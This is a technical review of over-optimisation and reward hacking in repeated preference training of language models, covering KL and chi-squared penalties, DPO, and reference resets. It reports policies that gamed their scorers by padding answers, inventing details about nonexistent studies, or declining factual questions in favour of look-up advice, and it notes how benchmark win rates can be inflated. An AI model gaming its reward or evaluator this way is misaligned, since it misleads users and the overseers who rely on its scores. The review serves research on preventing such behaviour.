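# Controls against over-optimisation in repeated preference training of language models

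## How repeated preference training works and how it goes wrong

Preference training usually comes after a language model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate good answers that people wrote. Developers collect pairs of the model's own answers, record which answer in each pair a person or another model prefers, and adjust the model towards answers of the preferred kind. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its appeal is that nobody has to define a good answer. *RLHF Deciphered*, a survey of the method by Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), gives the example of humour, where it is very hard to write down a criterion for a funny reply but much easier to pick the funnier of two.

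Developers often run preference training several times. In each round, the model writes new answers, a scorer rates them, and training pushes the model towards the high-scoring ones. But the score is only a proxy for quality, and training can raise it without helping the reader. Longer answers are the most familiar example. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, and they call the behaviours that cause it reward hacking.

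### One round of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y. One pass through the cycle is called a round, or an "iteration" in many papers.

In each round, the policy first samples two or more answers to each of several thousand prompts. People or a judge model (a language model that picks the better of two texts) then compare the answers. Each comparison is recorded as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

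The next step turns these comparisons into a reward model, which gives any single answer a numerical score r(x, y). It is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

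σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. The data also constrain the scores only for answers that resemble those in the comparisons. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a very flexible reward model trained on little feedback can give badly wrong scores to text unlike anything in its training data.

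Now the policy itself changes. In the reinforcement-learning version, training raises the average reward minus a charge for moving away from a frozen model, the reference model:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this training, makes small updates and keeps each one close to the previous policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average, dividing each answer's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation.

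Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that best solves the problem above gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turning that around expresses the reward through the policy, as β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss computed directly from the policy's probabilities for the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻:

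Loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Lowering this loss makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The original method uses one fixed set of comparisons. In repeated or "online" DPO, new pairs come from the current policy.

### Drift from the reference model, and the controls on training

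KL divergence, the quantity in the penalty, is an average over the policy's own answers:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], summed over all answers y

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. Suppose the reference model gives a short answer and a long answer with equal probability, and after training the policy gives the long one 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. At 99% it would be 0.64. With β at 0.1, the penalty for moving to 90% is 0.037 points of reward, so the move increases the reward net of the penalty once the long answer scores about 0.09 points more than the short one. A small, consistent error in the reward model is enough to create that gap. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and the divergence adds up across them, so full training runs reach much larger values than this example.

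The KL penalty is one of several controls, and they act at different points in the round.

| Point in the round | Control | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing answers and fitting the reward model | Retrained reward model | Adds comparisons between the policy's latest answers |
| Scoring | Ensemble | Combines the scores of several reward models |
| Scoring | Bounded reward | Limits what an extreme score can earn |
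| Scoring, or the DPO loss | Length penalty | Lowers an answer's reward or weight according to its number of tokens |
| Updating the policy | KL penalty | Charges for drift from the reference model |
| Between rounds | Reference reset | Replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy |
| During or between rounds | Updated penalties | Adjusts the strength of a penalty as training proceeds |

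### Over-optimisation

Studying over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because they have to assess quality repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation. Most later experiments are based on this design.

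They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Its divergence from the original policy follows from n alone, as log n − (n−1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers amounts to about 5.9 nats. The other method was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed these curves:

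Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence in nats. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Beyond these zero points, the policy is worse by the gold measure than before any optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they ran n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the very start of training.

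The constants a and b have different interpretations. Because the proxy score is noisy, the top-scoring answer probably owes part of its score to luck and will be somewhat worse than the score suggests. This effect, reflected in a, slows the rise in gold score but cannot by itself turn it into a fall. The fall is mostly reflected in b, which describes what happens when the policy produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy can keep favouring length even where longer answers are no longer better. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not over-optimise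 sooner.

One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, the highest-scoring was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was almost four times as high as the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34.

DPO can also over-optimise, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used to describe over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

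Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one in which the achievable gold gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence in nats. Drift beyond about log M therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so five hundred times the data supports only about twice the drift. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and small proxies, the formula fitted very well (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but plain log M reached 0.990, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the square root. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers rather than trained policies.

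In more recent training runs with a KL penalty, gold reward can level off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps and compared the gains in proxy and gold reward. Between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward. Gold reward stopped improving but then dropped very little, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

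A policy's behaviour can change greatly even when its gold score stays flat. Two of the proxy reward models had the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 79.8%, but policies trained against them developed opposite habits. Those trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in response to 97% to 100% of test questions. Those trained against the Llama proxy left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither proxy checked facts, and the Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident specifics while the Llama proxy gave them to answers that seemed diligent.

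### How researchers measure it

Gold reward is the most convenient measure because a model can supply it at every step of training, but its weakness is that the gold scorer is itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues state that their design captures the gap between proxy and gold, but not the gap between gold and what people want. The riddle also shows that second gap. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy gave the highest score to one about potholes, and the gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the sponge.

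Newer studies try to check the gold scorer, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models built on different model families, and judge models from two further families agreed with the result on 85% to 87% of pairs. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied story writing, where there are far fewer clear criteria for the gold scorer to apply. Their gold scorer matched the preferences implied by Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but it may judge a heavily optimised policy's stories less well. It also belonged to the same model family as the policies and the proxies, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also note that comparing mean proxy and gold scores misses disagreements among the highest-scoring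 answers, which influence training most, so they compare whole distributions of scores instead.

External benchmarks, such as exams with known answers, are scored without the reward model, but they can miss declines in abilities they don't test. In one experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU held steady while accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell.

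The usual measure for open-ended answers is a win rate, which is how often a judge model prefers the policy's answers to those of a fixed baseline. Raw win rates are easy to inflate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) varied only how much detail they asked the baseline model for. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions and a GPT-4 Turbo judge, rose from 22.9% when they asked it to be concise to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

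The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with separate terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero then estimates the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the win rate under the same prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, as one would expect if their training had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

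The length-controlled win rate has since become a standard measure. It removes the credit for extra length but does not penalise it, so a policy that doubles the length of its answers without improving them can keep its score. Drastically shortening answers can also inflate the score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but the length correction raised it to 25.9%, or to 12.2% when the regression included a safeguard against this manipulation. The measure does not correct for a judge's other preferences, so a policy could still raise its score by replacing padding with bullet points. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models chose answers formatted in markdown over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for human annotators. The human figure is based on only two people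 and 30 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Why repetition cuts both ways

Suppose a reward model learned from answers of 100 to 300 words, and the longer ones tended to be better. After a round of training, the policy writes 900-word answers, but the reward model's training data contains no comparison between a good 300-word answer and a padded 900-word one. People can provide such comparisons by judging samples from the new policy. Training the reward model on these comparisons makes it more accurate on the kind of answers the policy now writes.

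Gao and colleagues estimated the gain from training a fresh reward model in each round. They split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, and assumed that the constants a and b stay the same and that distances add up. Summing the reinforcement-learning curve over the rounds gives d(a − b·log d + b·log k), a gain of b·d·log k over a single round. Four rounds would add about 1.4·b·d. The gain comes entirely from the b term, which reflects the proxy's failure on unfamiliar outputs. The loss from ordinary noise in the scores does not change. The formula implies that gains grow without limit as rounds are added. Gao and colleagues say it must break down beyond some number of rounds, but they did not test it.

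The estimate depends on fresh judgements, which fresh answers alone do not supply. Raychev and colleagues ran online DPO with new pairs of stories from the current policy at every step, but the judge that ranked the pairs never changed. In one run, the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 on a chess-style Elo scale, then dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge ended at 542, even though that judge was less accurate on fixed test pairs. Many repeated-training schemes also use a frozen judge because it takes few resources. Their data stays up to date with the policy, but the judge's errors remain, so the policy can exploit them.

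Errors also carry over between rounds when each one starts from the previous round's policy. Training with a better reward model then has to undo those errors before it can improve anything. Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of training and found that retraining the reward model reduced over-optimisation but did not end it, and that policies that had gone badly wrong early on seldom recovered.

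Drift also accumulates across rounds. If each round's divergence is measured from that round's starting point, every round can stay within its limit while the total grows quickly. Under Gao and colleagues' assumption that the square roots of the divergences add, four rounds of 10 nats each leave the policy 160 nats from where it began.

New comparisons correct only the errors that the judge, whether a person or a model, can see. A judge that strongly prefers markdown will favour it in the second round as in the first, and the retrained reward model will learn the preference again from more data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this co-adaptation, in which the policy and its evaluator can settle on shared blind spots over successive rounds. The reward model and the judge then agree more and more closely, and someone looking only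 at measurements from within the training loop could not tell this from improvement.

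## The KL penalty within one round

The reference model in the KL penalty, π_ref, is normally the policy before preference training. Within a round, training adjusts the policy π to maximise J(π), its average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

### The best policy under the penalty

If the policy could take any form at all, the highest J would belong to the policy from which DPO is derived:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

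Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives it in a general form. Solving for the reward, as DPO does, gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Putting this in place of the reward in J makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

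The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π equals π*.

In this solution, if one answer's reward is Δ points higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by exp(Δ/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives a short and a long answer equal probability. If the long answer scores 0.22 points more, the best policy gives it 90% of the probability. If it scores a full point more, its odds become about 22,000 to 1. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, describe the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They add that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on a single top-scoring answer.

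The formula does not account for how reliable the reward model is on a particular answer. When the reward model scores an answer too highly, only a low probability under the reference model limits how likely that answer becomes.

### What the penalty is for and what it costs

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training comparisons, which usually come from the reference model or a similar model. Penalising the policy for answers the reference model would rarely give should therefore keep it close to answers the reward model can score reliably.

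This reasoning assumes that answers that are rare under the reference model are also unlike those the reward model was trained on, which is only roughly true. If the reference model often produces padded answers, the policy can shift towards padding with little penalty. A much better answer than usual may be rare, and the penalty discourages it as strongly as equally rare nonsense.

A stronger KL penalty can limit how much a policy improves. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares policies trained with PPO over a grid of settings, plotting each policy's score from a judge model against the length of its answers. A larger KL coefficient, β, stopped answers from growing excessively long, but it also kept the policy closer to the starting model and reduced its win rate against that model. With a cap on the reward for any answer, changing β made little difference.

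### Gao et al.: the penalty as early stopping

A useful penalty would both slow the policy's drift and steer it in better directions, so that the policy reached a higher gold reward for the same number of nats. Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, trained with several penalty strengths. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A run with a penalty followed the same curve as a run without one and settled at an earlier point on it, so stopping the unpenalised run at that point would have had the same effect.

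The penalty raised the proxy reward at any given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

Early stopping is useful if it keeps the policy near the peak of its gold reward. The right β depends on where that peak is, and developers can't find the peak from the proxy reward. Without a trusted outside measure of quality, they have little basis for choosing β.

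Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each update also slows the drift from the starting model. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit KL penalty did, and Gao and colleagues don't know why.

Part of the trouble may be that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much optimisation has occurred. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling did, both on the way up to the peak and on the way down. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds nats without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats.

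### DPO at different values of β

In DPO, β is part of the loss, and no separate term penalises drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers DPO and two similar methods, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

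For all three methods, win rates first rose and then fell as a lower β allowed more divergence. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with loose limits on divergence peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same β and began to degrade almost immediately. IPO kept divergence lower, and its largest model showed little or no over-optimisation. For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs indicated which policies were better, so a developer couldn't use them to decide when to stop training.

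In DPO, β gives weaker protection than its origin in the KL-penalised problem suggests. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference model. The data contain two contradictory comparisons: A beat B once, and B beat A once. The DPO loss is at its lowest whenever A and B have equal probability. An even split between A and B achieves that, but so does a policy that puts nearly all its probability on C, which appears in no comparison, and divides the rest equally between A and B. In reinforcement learning, the policy would sample C, and the KL term would penalise the shift towards it. The DPO loss has no term for C. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a great many answers are in the same position as C.

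Keeping the policy close to the reference model also made answer length account for more of the variation in the reward implied by the policy's probabilities. The researchers hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, relies on simple features such as length.

### Rare answers with extreme scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty could work in principle. They wrote the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty works depends heavily on how common extreme errors are.

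Suppose the reference model gives some answer a probability of 0.000001, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000 points above everything else. A policy that raises its probability to 0.01 and otherwise stays the same has a divergence of

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

The mean proxy reward rises by 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 points. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.008 points. For the penalty to outweigh the gain, β would have to be above about 120. But at that strength, a genuine one-point improvement would change an answer's odds by less than 1%, so the policy would learn almost nothing.

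The example depends on a one-in-a-million answer having an enormous score. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is light-tailed. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^(−t). In every row, the policy raises this chance to 1/t, which adds at least one point to the mean reward.

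| Tail | Score level t | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the policy | Cost in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy | 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Heavy | 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Light | 100 | e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Light | 10,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0001 | 1.00 |

When targeting rarer and more extreme scores, the KL divergence needed for the same gain falls towards zero with the heavy tail but stays near one nat with the light tail.

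Kwa and colleagues proved the general version. If the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target proxy reward and any KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. If true value is light-tailed, it can hardly improve when the divergence is small, even as the proxy reward grows without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

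They also show that the penalty is enough when error and true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit. Under these conditions, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but a policy that starts from a working chat model won't write random tokens.

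Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the experiment also included a search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the mean reward by less than 0.03 points. The search found nothing like the 1,000-point answer above, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a stronger search might find a worse case.

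These results imply that the penalty ought to work if errors are light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the independence assumption fails. They give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large, light-tailed errors on middling ones. Although its errors average out to zero at every level of quality, the answers with the very highest scores are nearly all middling ones with large positive errors, so picking them gives no improvement over the average.

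I find this a more plausible account of everyday reward hacking than extreme scores are.

A reward model that overrates padding makes moderate errors on ordinary answers, and those errors depend on what the answers are like. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference training has worked as well as it has.

### A penalty sweep against a language-model judge

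Modern training often replaces the reward model with a language model that grades answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), using a version of Gao and colleagues' design. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges trained on these grades then supplied the reward for GRPO training.

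The penalty test used the study's largest non-reasoning judge, a Qwen3-14B model that grades answers without first writing out its reasoning. Its agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers was high, at about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A Llama-3.1-8B policy was trained against this judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's grades showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

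This result is worse than Gao and colleagues' early stopping, which would at least have left the more heavily penalised policies at a better point on the curve. Even the largest weight may have been too small. GRPO divides each answer's lead by the standard deviation of the grades. If that deviation is one grade, then at a weight of 0.1 an answer two grades ahead has its odds multiplied by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. As the grades bunch together near 9, the deviation shrinks and smaller differences in grade have the same effect, so the penalty becomes weaker relative to the grades. A sweep well above 0.1 would test this, though the ODIN results suggest that the policy might then improve very little.

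### Where the penalty did help

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) got much better results with the KL penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. They trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold scorer. The starting policy had a gold reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

Most of that benefit comes from avoiding the collapse, and the improvement over the starting policy is only 0.44. The 16.81 also comes from the penalty strength that scored best on the gold reward among several tried. A developer who could measure the gold reward could also have stopped the unpenalised run at its peak. So the result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding.

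Mukobi and colleagues found that a KL penalty can also preserve variety in a model's answers. Their method repeatedly samples a batch of answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the policy to imitate it. Without a penalty, LLaMA-7B earned the highest rewards but ended up giving nearly the same answer to different questions. With a KL weight of 0.35, its answers stayed almost as varied as the original model's, for slightly less reward. Their penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. It is large when the policy stops giving answers that the reference model would give, which makes it well suited to preserving variety, so the result may not carry over to the standard penalty.

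Model size doesn't explain why the penalty worked in some of these experiments and not in others, since it preserved variety in a 7-billion-parameter model but failed to stop hacking in one with 8 billion. The type of judge might matter. Laidlaw and colleagues used a conventional reward model, while Liu and colleagues used a language model that grades on a short scale, where most policies eventually reached the top grade. Training length might also matter, since Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, which gives a policy time to find an exploit even if the penalty slows it down. None of the experiments varied these factors separately, so it is unclear which one matters.

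The studies differ most clearly in how they defined success. The penalty looks good when they compare it with an unpenalised policy that has already collapsed, or when they measure variety or length, but it looks poor when they test whether the policy reaches a higher gold reward than it would have by stopping early.

### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence charges for the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and logarithms grow slowly. Chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

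χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1] over the policy's own answers

In the example of the 1,000-point answer, the probability ratio is 10,000, but its logarithm is only 9.2. The KL divergence is 0.082, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100. With β at 0.1, replacing KL with chi-squared raises the penalty from 0.008 points to 10, which cancels the whole gain.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) compared how far the best policy under each penalty can raise an answer's probability when rewards lie between 0 and R. Under KL alone, the probability can grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared term lowers the limit to roughly 1 + R/β. With R at 5 and β at 0.5, that is a factor of 11 instead of 22,000.

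Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee for chi-squared penalties that starts from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the reference model's own answers. With both rewards measured in standard deviations over those answers:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1. The square root is then 0.6, so a policy that gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward must gain at least 0.375 of true reward. A proxy gain of 0.5 would not guarantee any true gain. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The theorem doesn't show that a policy with a guaranteed true gain exists, and applying it requires some measurements of true quality to estimate ρ.

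Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, applies the idea to DPO by replacing the log-ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm and clipping extreme values. The logarithm is needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, where the derivation of DPO no longer holds.

The guarantee for χPO depends on coverage, which is how well the comparison data represent the answers a policy would give. Coverage is measured by C, the average of π/π_ref over the policy's answers, which is large for a policy that favours answers the data rarely contain. With n comparisons, χPO falls short of any other policy by at most an amount that scales with √(C/n), where C is calculated for that other policy. It therefore does about as well as any policy that the data cover well. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent,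 which the data may cover very poorly.

The guarantee has demanding conditions. The ideal β depends on quantities that nobody can observe, and the bound contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when R is 5. More importantly, "true reward" in the theorem means whatever reward explains the judges' choices. The method protects against errors caused by too little data, but if the judges like padding, padding is part of the reward that χPO is meant to recover.

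There is little evidence from language models. Huang and colleagues' work is mainly theoretical, with one comparison against DPO on summarising Reddit posts. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty reached a gold reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for KL, a difference smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27 across five training runs. The chi-squared results varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Across all of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, the chi-squared penalty also tended to be less sensitive to the choice of strength.

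Chi-squared penalties also offer little extra protection against a bias towards answers that are already common. If the reference model writes the long answer half the time and the policy writes it 99% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is only about 2. The KL divergence is 0.64 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.96, so the two penalties are similar at the same β.

Laidlaw and colleagues' larger gains came from penalising differences from the reference policy in the situations a policy reached, as well as in its actions. This worked much better than penalising differences in actions alone because, in tasks with many steps, small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies that stayed close to the reference policy's choice of doses still produced very different blood sugar levels. The two penalties are identical for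 a model that gives one answer to one prompt, but they differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

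## Keeping, moving or resetting the reference model between rounds

Before each new round, developers must decide which model the KL penalty measures drift from. If they keep the original reference model, the penalty limits how far the policy can move across all rounds. If they replace it with the policy from the previous round, the penalty limits only the movement within the new round. Developers separately choose which policy each round starts from, and Wolf and colleagues' experiments address that second choice.

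### The best policy after several rounds

Let π₀ be the original model and r_k the reward in round k. With a fixed reference, the formula for the best policy in a single round applies in every round (∝ means "is proportional to"):

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r_k(x, y)/β)

When the reference model is kept fixed, the best policy in each round does not depend on rewards from earlier rounds. If the reward also stays the same, the second round has the same best policy as the first, and further rounds can only bring the actual policy closer to it.

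With a moving reference, the previous policy takes the place of π₀:

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_(k−1)(y|x) · exp(r_k(x, y)/β)

The same formula gives π_(k−1) in terms of π_(k−2), and so on back to the original model. Substituting each into the next adds up the rewards:

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp([r₁(x, y) + … + r_k(x, y)]/β)

If k rounds all use the same reward r, the rewards sum to k·r, and dividing k·r by the penalty strength β is the same as dividing r by β/k. So k rounds, each anchored to the previous policy, have the same best policy as one round with penalty strength β/k. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It assumes that training finds the exact optimum in every round.

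Suppose the original model gives an exploitative answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 3 points above every other answer. With β at 1, a round makes the answer's odds e³, or about 20, times its odds under the reference model.

| Round | Probability, fixed reference | Probability, moving reference | Nats from the previous policy, moving reference | Nats from the original model, moving reference |
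| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 17% | 80% | 0.97 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 17% | 99% | 0.17 | 4.48 |

A single round with β at 1/3 would also give 99%. The KL divergence from the moving reference is smallest in the third round, when the policy almost always gives the exploitative answer. Anyone using a moving reference therefore needs to track the distance from the original model separately.

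Suppose new comparisons after the first round correct the reward model, so that the exploitative answer's advantage over the others drops from 3 to 0. With a fixed reference, the best policy immediately returns to giving that answer 1% of the time. With a moving reference, the rate stays at 17%, because the reference model now gives the answer that often and the new reward neither favours nor penalises it. The rate falls only if the reward model scores the answer below the others. If the score is 1 point below, the moving reference needs three rounds to bring the rate back to 1%, or nine if the correction comes only after the third round.

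Adding up the rewards also has an advantage when developers retrain the reward model every round. Errors that differ between versions partly cancel in the sum, while real differences in quality accumulate, as do errors that every version shares.

### How a fixed reference can stall learning

The same arithmetic applies to a rare answer that really is better. A fixed penalty would hold it at 17%, which is the basic argument for resets.

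In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 136,000 tasks in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The rewards were verifiable, meaning that a program checks the answer, for example by running code against test cases. Even with β at only 0.0001, the KL term could dominate the loss as training went on, and the policy changed less and less. To counter this, they used a hard reset, which copies the current policy into the reference model and clears the optimiser's stored state.

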